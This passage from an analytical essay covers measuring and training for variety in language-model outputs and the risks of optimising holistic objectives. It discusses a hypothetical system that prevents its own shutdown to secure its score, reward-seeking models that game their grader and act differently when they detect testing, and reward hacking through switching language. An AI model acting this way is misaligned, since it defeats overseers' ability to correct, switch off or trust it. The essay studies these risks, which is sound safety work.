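These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar we should expect the answers to be. Answers to different requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two sensible answers to the same request will have a lot in common. Using data from Jiang and colleagues, they looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Half of these pairs scored above about 0.7, and 20%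 to 32% scored above 0.8. By comparison, 61% of all the pairs that Jiang and colleagues collected with a setting meant to increase variety scored above 0.8. So the models do repeat ideas, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same question.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested 15 models, most of them newer, and found an average similarity of 0.805 between a model's answers to the same request. About 80% of these models' metaphors for time involved a river. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may be no more repetitive than we are. Neither team had human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

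There is some evidence that using AI makes people's own work more alike. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites a study by Doshi and Hauser in which AI assistance could improve the ratings of individual stories while making the stories more similar. It also cites Padmakumar and He, who found that essays became less diverse when people wrote them with an early OpenAI model. Doshi and Hauser's result resembles MacAskill's moral public good in that each writer has a reason to accept the help, even though readers may end up with a less varied collection.

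### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose a way to get more varied answers without training. They ask a model for five jokes and the probability of each, instead of for one joke. They measured variety as 1 minus the average similarity of the answers, expressed as a percentage. Averaged across models, variety rose from 11% to 22% for poems, from 22% to 35% for stories and from 30% to 63% for jokes. People also rated pairs of jokes as less similar, with the average rating rising from 1.83 to 3.01 on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

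Most of the improvement for jokes came from asking for several at once. Asking for five jokes without probabilities raised the human rating to 2.93. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found that asking for probabilities worked about as well as asking for all the answers together, or slightly worse. When a model writes five jokes in one response, it can make the fifth depend on the first four, which it can't do across five separate runs. The method therefore works for one person who wants several jokes, but not when different people each want a single joke.

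### Rewarding rare answers

Developers can also build variety into training. Lanchantin and colleagues' method, Diverse Preference Optimization or DivPO, changes which answers the model learns from:

1. The model writes a number of answers to the same request.
2. A reward model scores the quality of each answer.
3. Answers near the top of the range of scores form one pool, and answers near the bottom form another.
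4. The method picks the most unusual answer from the top pool and the least unusual from the bottom pool.
5. Training makes the first of these more likely relative to the second.

The standard method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), compares the best answer with the worst. DivPO does the same if each pool contains only one answer, and larger pools give variety more influence. Lanchantin and colleagues tried three measures of how unusual an answer is: how unlikely the model is to produce it, how rare its words are among the other answers, and another language model's judgment.

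In one experiment, researchers asked a model with 8 billion parameters for 10,000 random characters, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Before training, the model named more than 10% of them Astrid. The researchers measured variety as the number of different names, cities or occupations divided by the number of valid answers, and averaged the three results. The average was 24% before training. It fell to 9% when the model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) on its own latest answers, and rose to 54% with diverse preference optimization (DivPO). The average quality score that the reward model gave the answers barely changed.

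When the task was less simple, more variety came with lower quality. When the model had to list five words for a story with a given title, DivPO produced 75% more variety than DPO, but the quality score was 6% lower. In complete stories generated from these words, the same setting gave 15% more distinct words than DPO and a 2% lower quality score. Larger pools raised these figures to 30% and 7%. The method doesn't determine the best trade-off, so the developer still has to decide how much quality to give up.

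### Rewarding quality and variety together

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) include variety in the reward in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. Their method, called DARLING, generates eight answers to each request, and a classifier trained on human judgements groups them by meaning. Each answer's diversity score is the proportion of the other answers that differ from it in meaning. DARLING multiplies this score by the answer's quality score, then makes answers with above-average combined scores more likely and the rest less likely.

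Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them use the same pun on "bug". Each of those two differs from two of the other three jokes, so its diversity score is 2/3. The other two jokes score 1. If all four have a quality of 6, the puns earn 4 each and the other jokes earn 6 each. A repeated pun would need a quality of 9 to earn 6. This is a set-level objective, because the same pun would earn its full 6 if no other joke had used it.

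The table compares DARLING with GRPO, a standard method that rewards only quality. The first results column gives the average number of answers with different meanings on a novelty test. The second shows how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answers to those of a comparison model.

| Model and training | Different answers | Preferred by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, before training | 5.28 | 32% |
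| Quality only (GRPO) | 2.08 | 49% |
| DivPO | 4.34 | 44% |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55% |
| 70 billion parameters, before training | 2.95 | 45% |
| Quality only (GRPO) | 2.31 | 73% |
| DARLING | 4.26 | 80% |

Training for quality alone removed more than half of the smaller model's variety. DARLING restored it and produced better answers than GRPO. The main exception was a set of hard prompts, on which the smaller model's win rate was 31% with DARLING and 34% with GRPO, though the margins of error overlap. The quality results also depend on GPT-4o's judgement. Jiang and colleagues found that language models' ratings agree less with people's when the answers are similar in quality, which is when a preference for variety matters most.

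Moorhouse and MacAskill suggested multiplying factors such as happiness and diversity because a future that lacks one of them might be worth little. Li and colleagues multiplied their two scores for the more practical reason that the scores use different scales. When they put the scores on a common scale and added them instead, the results were similar, so their experiment gives little support to either multiplying or adding as an account of value.

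DARLING also helped with competition mathematics, where a varied set of attempts is more likely to include one that works. Compared with GRPO, it raised the chance of solving a problem in one attempt by 3.5 percentage points for a 4-billion-parameter model and by 1.9 points for a 14-billion-parameter model. With 128 attempts, the gains were about 8 and 10 points. So even a developer who cared only about correct answers would have a reason to reward variety during training.

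In another test, the researchers asked which shop to try first for a leather wallet. Before training with DARLING, the larger model answered Amazon all four times. Afterward, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again. A customer who asks once gets one suggestion either way, so the variety appears only when many customers ask.

*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several related methods, including one that rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness. All of them need a way to decide which answers count as different.

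### The Vendi Score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, propose a general measure that we can interpret as the effective number of different items in a set. We first choose a rule that gives any two items a similarity, with 1 for identical items and 0 for wholly different ones. For n items, we write these similarities in an n × n matrix, divide every entry by n, and find the matrix's eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, which add up to 1. As *VendiRL* (2025) sets out in adapting the measure to train agents in varied skills, the score is

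VS = e^−(λ₁ ln λ₁ + λ₂ ln λ₂ + … + λₙ ln λₙ),

where an eigenvalue of 0 contributes nothing.

| Set | Eigenvalues above 0 | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical stories | 1 | 1 |
| Two stories with similarity 0.8 | 0.9, 0.1 | 1.38 |
| Two wholly different stories | 1/2, 1/2 | 2 |
| Three wholly different stories | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3 |
| The same three and a copy of one | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 2.83 |

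The Vendi Score reflects all three parts of Stirling's account of diversity: the number of kinds, the balance between them and how much they differ. But the last row shows a problem with using it to measure value. Adding a copy lowers the score because it makes the set less balanced. If the items were excellent lives, maximising the score would mean treating the copy as a loss. On the Saturation View, an additional excellent life may add very little value, but it never makes the world worse.

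The score also depends on choices that can't be settled mathematically. Two stories with the same plot in different words are nearly identical if we compare plots and very different if we compare words. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds another choice, a number q that sets how much rare items count, and recommends a q between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity. Suppose one set has 98 copies of one story and two other, completely different stories, while a second set has 50 copies of each of two completely different stories. The second set scores 2 at either end of that range, but the first scores about 2.5 if q is 0.1 and about 1.4 if q is 0.5. So even within the recommended range, the designer's choice of q can determine which set scores as more diverse.

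### Surface differences and small sets

A high score may reflect differences that few people care about. Li and colleagues tried replacing their classifier with a count of the four-word sequences in an answer that appeared in none of the other answers. The smaller model then gave 3.59 different answers on the novelty test, compared with 5.49 with the classifier. When they used the same count to train the model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems, it often earned the reward by switching to another language or commenting on how hard the problem was.

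Measures based on meaning can also mislead. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write metaphors as a poet known for startling imagery, and scored the results with a close relative of the Vendi Score. The average score for a topic rose from 44 to 120, so a developer who looked only at this measure would think that variety had nearly tripled. But when a language model sorted the metaphors by main idea, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily have been chance. The sorting was imperfect, since the language model couldn't classify around 40% of the new metaphors.

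These experiments also involve very small sets compared with a population. DARLING compares eight answers at a time, and its reward for a new kind of answer shrinks quickly as the model's range of ideas grows. If a model already spreads its answers evenly over 20 ideas, an answer that uses one of them will differ from 95% of the others on average. An answer with a new idea would differ from all of them, so it would earn only about 5% more than a familiar one of the same quality. With 200 ideas, it would earn about 0.5% more. Comparing more answers at a time wouldn't change these percentages. A model could therefore do almost as well as possible on this objective with a few hundred ideas, whereas Forethought suggests that a near-best future might need trillions of trillions of kinds of life or experience.

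## Can a holistic objective be optimised safely?

When Li and colleagues rewarded a model for unusual four-word sequences in its answers to mathematics problems, it often earned the reward by switching to another language. This is a mild case of overoptimisation, which means pursuing a measured stand-in for a goal so hard that results on the goal itself get worse. The researchers could see the problem by reading the answers. Such a mistake would be much harder to spot if an AI system used a similar measure to decide which lives a civilisation should contain.

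### What the objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a system that maximises an objective that includes only some of the features of the world people value. In the model, more of any feature is better, other things equal, but resources are limited, so past a certain point the system can increase one feature only by reducing another.

One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being, but their objective includes only the first two. The site's value is the sum of these four features, whose squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and no feature can fall below 0.

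| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 | 49 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 625 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 0 |

The sum rises at first, because the site had little revenue or engagement, but ends lower than it began. The last column multiplies the features instead, as Moorhouse and MacAskill suggested we might do for the value of a future. On this measure, optimisation helps far more at first but leaves nothing of value at the end. So an omission can do more damage when value is holistic, because losing one feature can take away the value of the others.

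Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible level. They also show that optimisation is certain to push value below any given level if going far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or very bad, and if some omitted feature can fall far enough. Neither result requires value to be additive.

The Saturation View doesn't meet the conditions of the second result, because it sets a floor on how low a world can score. But the first result doesn't depend on how people value the features, so a system that maximised only happiness could still reduce variety to the minimum.

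### The wallpaper problem

An obvious remedy is to include variety in the objective. The system then needs a rule for deciding which lives count as different, and errors in that rule are unusually easy to exploit.

Suppose each type of life adds x/(x + 1) to a future's value, where x is the total welfare of everyone living that type of life. Forethought uses this curve in its nine-cell grid. If a civilisation divides 1,000 units of welfare equally among 20 distinct types, its future is worth 20 × 50/51 = 19.6. Now suppose the system's measure counts two lives as different types if their homes have different wallpaper. If the 1,000 units are divided equally among 100 types that differ only in wallpaper, the future scores 100 × 10/11 = 90.9. Its true value is 1,000/1,001, or about 1, because the lives are all really of one type. A system choosing between these two futures would pick the second,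 because it has the higher score.

An objective that summed welfare would score both options at 1,000, so the system would have no reason to change the wallpaper. An objective that rewards variety gives it a reason to look for any difference that counts as variety and takes no resources to produce. There are many such differences, since just 20 yes-or-no details of a room's decoration allow over a million combinations.

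The Saturation View avoids this problem in principle, because its map places two lives that differ only in wallpaper so close together that they cover almost the same region. But the distances on the map come from our judgements about value, and a system that used the map would need distances between kinds of life that nobody has yet imagined.

Getting most of the measure right may not be enough. Suppose 90% of the score depends on real types and 10% on wallpapers, with the same curve for each. Developing each real type after the first uses resources that could have produced 10 units of welfare, while new wallpapers require no resources. The table shows which choice gives the highest score, depending on how many wallpapers the system can generate.

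| Wallpapers available | Real types chosen | Measured score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | 52.6 | 58.3 |
| 100 | 75 | 59.6 | 58.2 |
| 1,000 | 61 | 76.2 | 52.9 |
| 10,000 | 19 | 92.5 | 18.6 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 99.9 | 1.0 |

A new real type adds at most 0.9 points to the score. It also uses up 10 units of welfare, which would otherwise add nearly a full point to the part of the score that counts wallpaper when wallpapers are plentiful, so the system stops developing new types. A developer who tested the measure on a system that could generate only 100 wallpapers would see almost nothing wrong.

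The metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected, written in the style of a startling poet, are a small example of the gap between measured and real variety.

### What an overseer can check

A holistic score can also depend on facts that nobody can observe. Suppose a system proposes to create a community with 10 units of welfare. If nothing like it exists, the community adds 0.91 to the value of the world. If distant civilisations already contain 1,000 units of the same type, the community adds about 0.00001. On total utilitarianism, it adds 10 in both cases. An overseer would probably have to rely on the system's estimate of what exists elsewhere, so the system could gain approval by claiming that such lives were rare.

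Inspecting the parts of a civilisation doesn't tell us how varied the whole is. Suppose 1,000 inspectors each visit a different colony, and each finds 20 kinds of life. The civilisation could contain 20,000 kinds, or only the same 20 in every colony.

Comparing lives from different colonies would help the inspectors. If there were a trillion equally common kinds of life, a random sample of 10 million lives would contain, on average, about 50 pairs of the same kind. If there were two trillion, it would contain about 25. But the inspectors would need access to every colony and a reliable way to tell whether two lives were of the same kind. If they used the system's own measure, they would also treat differences in wallpaper as differences in kind.

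An optimiser might also sacrifice individuals to improve the pattern. Livermore's Lifesaving Medicine case showed that valuing diversity can count against people whose way of life is common, and a powerful system could go much further. Suppose 999 people live the same kind of life, each at welfare 1. Forcing ten of them into a new kind of life would reduce the old kind's value by only about 0.00001. Even if the ten lost 99% of their welfare, the new kind would add about 0.09, so the change would count as an improvement. If value saturated more slowly, this would happen only in much larger populations, but many more people could then be sacrificed.

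### Does a ceiling make a system cautious?

A ceiling on value does remove the danger of fanaticism, in which a system would gamble a thriving civilisation on ever smaller chances of ever larger gains.

A system with a bounded objective could still try to take control. Suppose it would score 99 out of a possible 100 points if left running, but there is a 1% chance that people will switch it off first and it will score nothing. Preventing the shutdown would add about 1 point to its expected score, as much as perfecting the rest of its plan. A ceiling makes extra resources less valuable to the system, but the system can still gain by making success more certain.

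The ceiling also has a drawback, because a system close to it has almost no reason to help anyone further. A floor creates the matching problem, which Forethought calls "cheap suffering", where a system close to the floor has almost no reason to prevent more suffering.

### Would training produce the intended aim?

A developer might specify exactly the right objective and still train a system that pursues something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies models that try to please their grader, the process that scores their answers. Such a model behaves just like one with the intended aim whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

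To tell the two apart, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing a task and that the company's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between finishing a task and keeping a promise.

The researchers tried this on versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. None of these versions had received safety training, so we can't infer from the results how the released model would behave. But the comparison is good evidence that training made the model more sensitive to what it believed the grader rewarded.

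Training another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests had a similar effect, increasing its average shift towards the grader's supposed preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

A reward-seeking system trained for variety would aim at whatever its grader counted as variety. If the grader counted different wallpaper as variety, the system would aim for that, even if it understood that its developers meant something else. More training examples might not help, because a reward-seeker that correctly predicts what the grader will reward earns full reward. Once the system could act without a grader, it might have no reason to pursue variety.

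Researchers are now trying to explain why traits like this spread during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause.

One possible cause is variety in the training. An earlier blog post, *Physics of RL*, uses a simple mathematical model to suggest that training on a wider range of tasks makes reward-seeking more likely. An AI can learn each task through skills specific to that task or by working out what the grader rewards. If the second approach works better on average and carries over between tasks at least as well, then with enough different tasks it can become dominant even if it was rare at the start. The model assumes that getting better at one approach never helps with the other, which the post describes as unrealistic. If the conclusion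 is right, a developer who wants a system to value variety everywhere faces a dilemma, because the natural approach is to train it in many different situations, and that would make reward-seeking more likely.

Training can also spread traits that nobody meant to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If each answer has a fixed trait score s, and training multiplies its probability by ω, the average level of the trait changes by the covariance of ω and s. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are eccentric, and a reward for novelty multiplies their probability by 1.5 because they tend to be novel. The covariance is then 0.1, so the share of eccentric answers rises to 30%.

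The evidence about reward-seeking is mixed. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce Højmark and colleagues' result with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Good traits can also generalise from training. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, report that OpenAI trained a model to show traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios, and that it improved on several broader tests of alignment. They reproduced the main results with one open model but found much weaker effects in others.

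A system that learned to value variety in familiar cases might still not extend that aim to new cases as we would. In *Training for Alignment*, Gao and Wolitzky (2026) model an agent that a developer can train only in some situations. The agent adjusts its preferences in response to the training, then acts on them everywhere else. If its preferences could take any form, training gives the developer no reliable benefit beyond the trained situations.

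In one model, easily changed preferences help if the developer knows which preferences the agent could end up with and full alignment is one of them. Otherwise, they can be harmful. Developers can train a system on sets of jokes, and perhaps on simulated towns, but they would be relying on it to generalise correctly to galaxies.

### Weaker optimisation and smaller steps

Developers could protect individuals by limiting how a system may pursue variety, for example by forbidding it to make anyone's life worse without their consent. That rule would protect the ten people from being forced into a new way of life. It wouldn't help with the wallpaper, which harms nobody, and it is hard to apply to people who don't exist yet, since they can't consent.

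Another approach is to make the system uncertain about which objective is right. Suppose it assigns equal probability to three measures of variety, only one of which counts differences in wallpaper. The 100 wallpapers score 90.9, 1 and 1, an average of 31, while the 20 distinct types score 19.6 on all three, so a system that maximised the average score would still choose the wallpapers.

A system that maximised the lowest of the three scores would choose the distinct types. But if one of the measures counted all lives as alike, no future could score more than 1 on it, and the system would have almost no reason to increase variety. Uncertainty is more useful if it leads the system to ask people which differences matter before it acts.

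In 2016 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a milder optimiser, which she called a quantilizer. It starts with a source of fairly safe options, such as plans that human experts might write, ranks them by the objective, and chooses at random from, say, the top 1%. Suppose one plan in a million exploits the wallpaper error. A system that searched for the highest score would choose that plan. A quantilizer would have at most a one in 10,000 chance of choosing it, because restricting the choice to the top 1% makes any plan at most 100 times as likely as before.

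This protection weakens as decisions accumulate. After 10,000 independent decisions, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of a bad plan, the chance of at least one bad plan is about 63%. Quantilizers also need a supply of mostly safe plans, and nobody has experience planning a civilisation of digital minds.

People could also correct the objective as they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's method includes whichever features would currently benefit most from extra resources. On the website, these are revenue and engagement at first. Once all four features reach 5, the sum is as high as possible and no further exchange would be an improvement, so the designers can stop. The method works only if the system doesn't waste resources, moves slowly enough for people to react, and lets them change its objective or switch it off.

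The guarantee also assumes that a state halfway between two others is never worth less than the average of the two. Organic unities can violate this. Suppose a library without readers and readers without a library each make things worse overall, but the two together are extremely valuable. If people approved only steps that were improvements by themselves, they would add neither and never reach the combination.

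Small steps are most useful when we can reverse them. Once we have created a trillion people, we can't undo that without killing them, so leaving most galaxies empty for a while would keep more options open than filling them according to a plan we intended to revise.

All these methods eventually rely on people noticing when something goes wrong. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognise when researchers are testing them for reward-seeking and choose the answer they expect the researchers to approve of. Good behaviour under oversight is therefore weak evidence of how a system would behave once nobody could correct it.

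### Leaving variety to free people

The Cosmos Institute would rather variety be a by-product of free people developing in their own directions than have any person or machine try to maximise it. It draws on Wilhelm von Humboldt, who argued that people need both freedom and a variety of situations to develop their abilities, and on John Stuart Mill, who defended "experiments in living" because nobody can know in advance which life will suit them. It also cites Karl Popper's argument that we can't predict what people will discover, because to predict a discovery we would already have to know it.

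This approach avoids the wallpaper problem because people who choose their own lives aren't trying to score well on a measure of variety. It also gives us a different reason to object to the monoculture, which is that a designer chose everyone's life for them.

Robert Nozick had described institutions for such a society in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He doubted that one kind of community could be best for people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and Picasso. In his framework for utopia, people may found communities on any principles they like and try to attract members, but they can't force anyone to join or stay. A community can be very strict as long as its members can leave. Nozick contrasted designing the best society with filtering, in which people try many kinds of community and abandon the ones that don't work. Filtering requires much less knowledge than design,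 because nobody has to know in advance which communities will succeed.

A planner can reply that freedom doesn't guarantee variety. In the earlier example of ten groups, every group freely chose the same life, although they would all have preferred a varied future. Copying makes this problem worse. Suppose 1,000 digital communities start equal in size, and one doubles its population each year by making copies. After 20 years, it contains over 99.9% of everyone alive, even if nobody is forced to join or stay. The right to leave lets its members choose how to live, but not whether to be created.

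Cosmos accepts that some futures are much better than others, so it can't object to comparing them. A commenter on its essay favours theorising and then correcting the theory when it conflicts with reality, and doubts that ignoring the question would work better. Somebody will also have to decide who may make copies, and any rule will affect how varied the future is. But we could limit how fast a community may copy itself without knowing the value of every possible population. Cosmos's argument therefore seems stronger against a system that optimises a complete score than against rules that prevent one kind of life from crowding out the rest.

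### Can we prove that a planner is aligned?

Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, ask what can be guaranteed about an AI planner before it takes power. They call a policy "probably approximately aligned" if, from any state of society, its expected long-run social welfare is within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ. They prove that such a policy exists given a sufficiently accurate model of how the planner's actions affect society. Their planner simulates the results of each action, asks a sample of citizens to rate them, and chooses the action with the best estimated long-run result.

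The proof requires the model's error, measured by a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, to be less than

ε²(1 − γ)⁴ / (8ΔW²)

for every state and every action. Here γ is the weight of welfare in the next period relative to this one, and ΔW is the difference between the best and worst possible long-run welfare. If γ is 0.99 and we accept a loss of 1% of that difference, the error must be below about 10⁻¹³. A model that met this standard would never misjudge the probability of any event in the next period by more than about one in 4 million. A less accurate model might be good enough, because the proof gives a sufficient condition and not a necessary one. But no existing model of a society is anywhere near this accurate.

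Even with a perfect model, the proof would not satisfy a holist. Berdoz and Wattenhofer combine citizens' ratings with a power mean, the kind of function that Pardeshi and colleagues' algorithm learns. The two also accept Anonymity and a weak form of Pareto, so facts other than welfare can only break ties. If a million people would each have a welfare of 100 if they lived identical lives and 99 if they lived varied ones, a perfectly aligned planner would choose the identical lives.

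Berdoz and Wattenhofer also propose a way to stop any AI system from taking destructive actions, which are those that could lead to a state where even the best policy would give unsatisfactory results. The same welfare function determines which actions count as destructive, so the safeguard would allow actions that lead to a happy monoculture.

There is some room for variety, because citizens rate the whole state of society and not just their own circumstances. If they cared enough about living in a varied world, they could rate it above the monoculture, and the planner would follow their ratings. But Berdoz and Wattenhofer assume a fixed population whose preferences never change, so their guarantee doesn't cover the choice of whom to create, which is what makes monoculture a serious possibility. A planner with that choice could create people who were perfectly satisfied with being copies.

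A holist could replace the power mean with a formula that rewards variety. The planning part of the proof would probably still hold, because it mainly requires a bounded score for each state of society. But citizens can't measure a civilisation's variety by reporting how satisfied they are, so the developer would still have to specify which lives count as different. If trivial differences such as wallpaper counted, the proof would still guarantee a score close to the maximum, but not that the lives differed in ways that matter.
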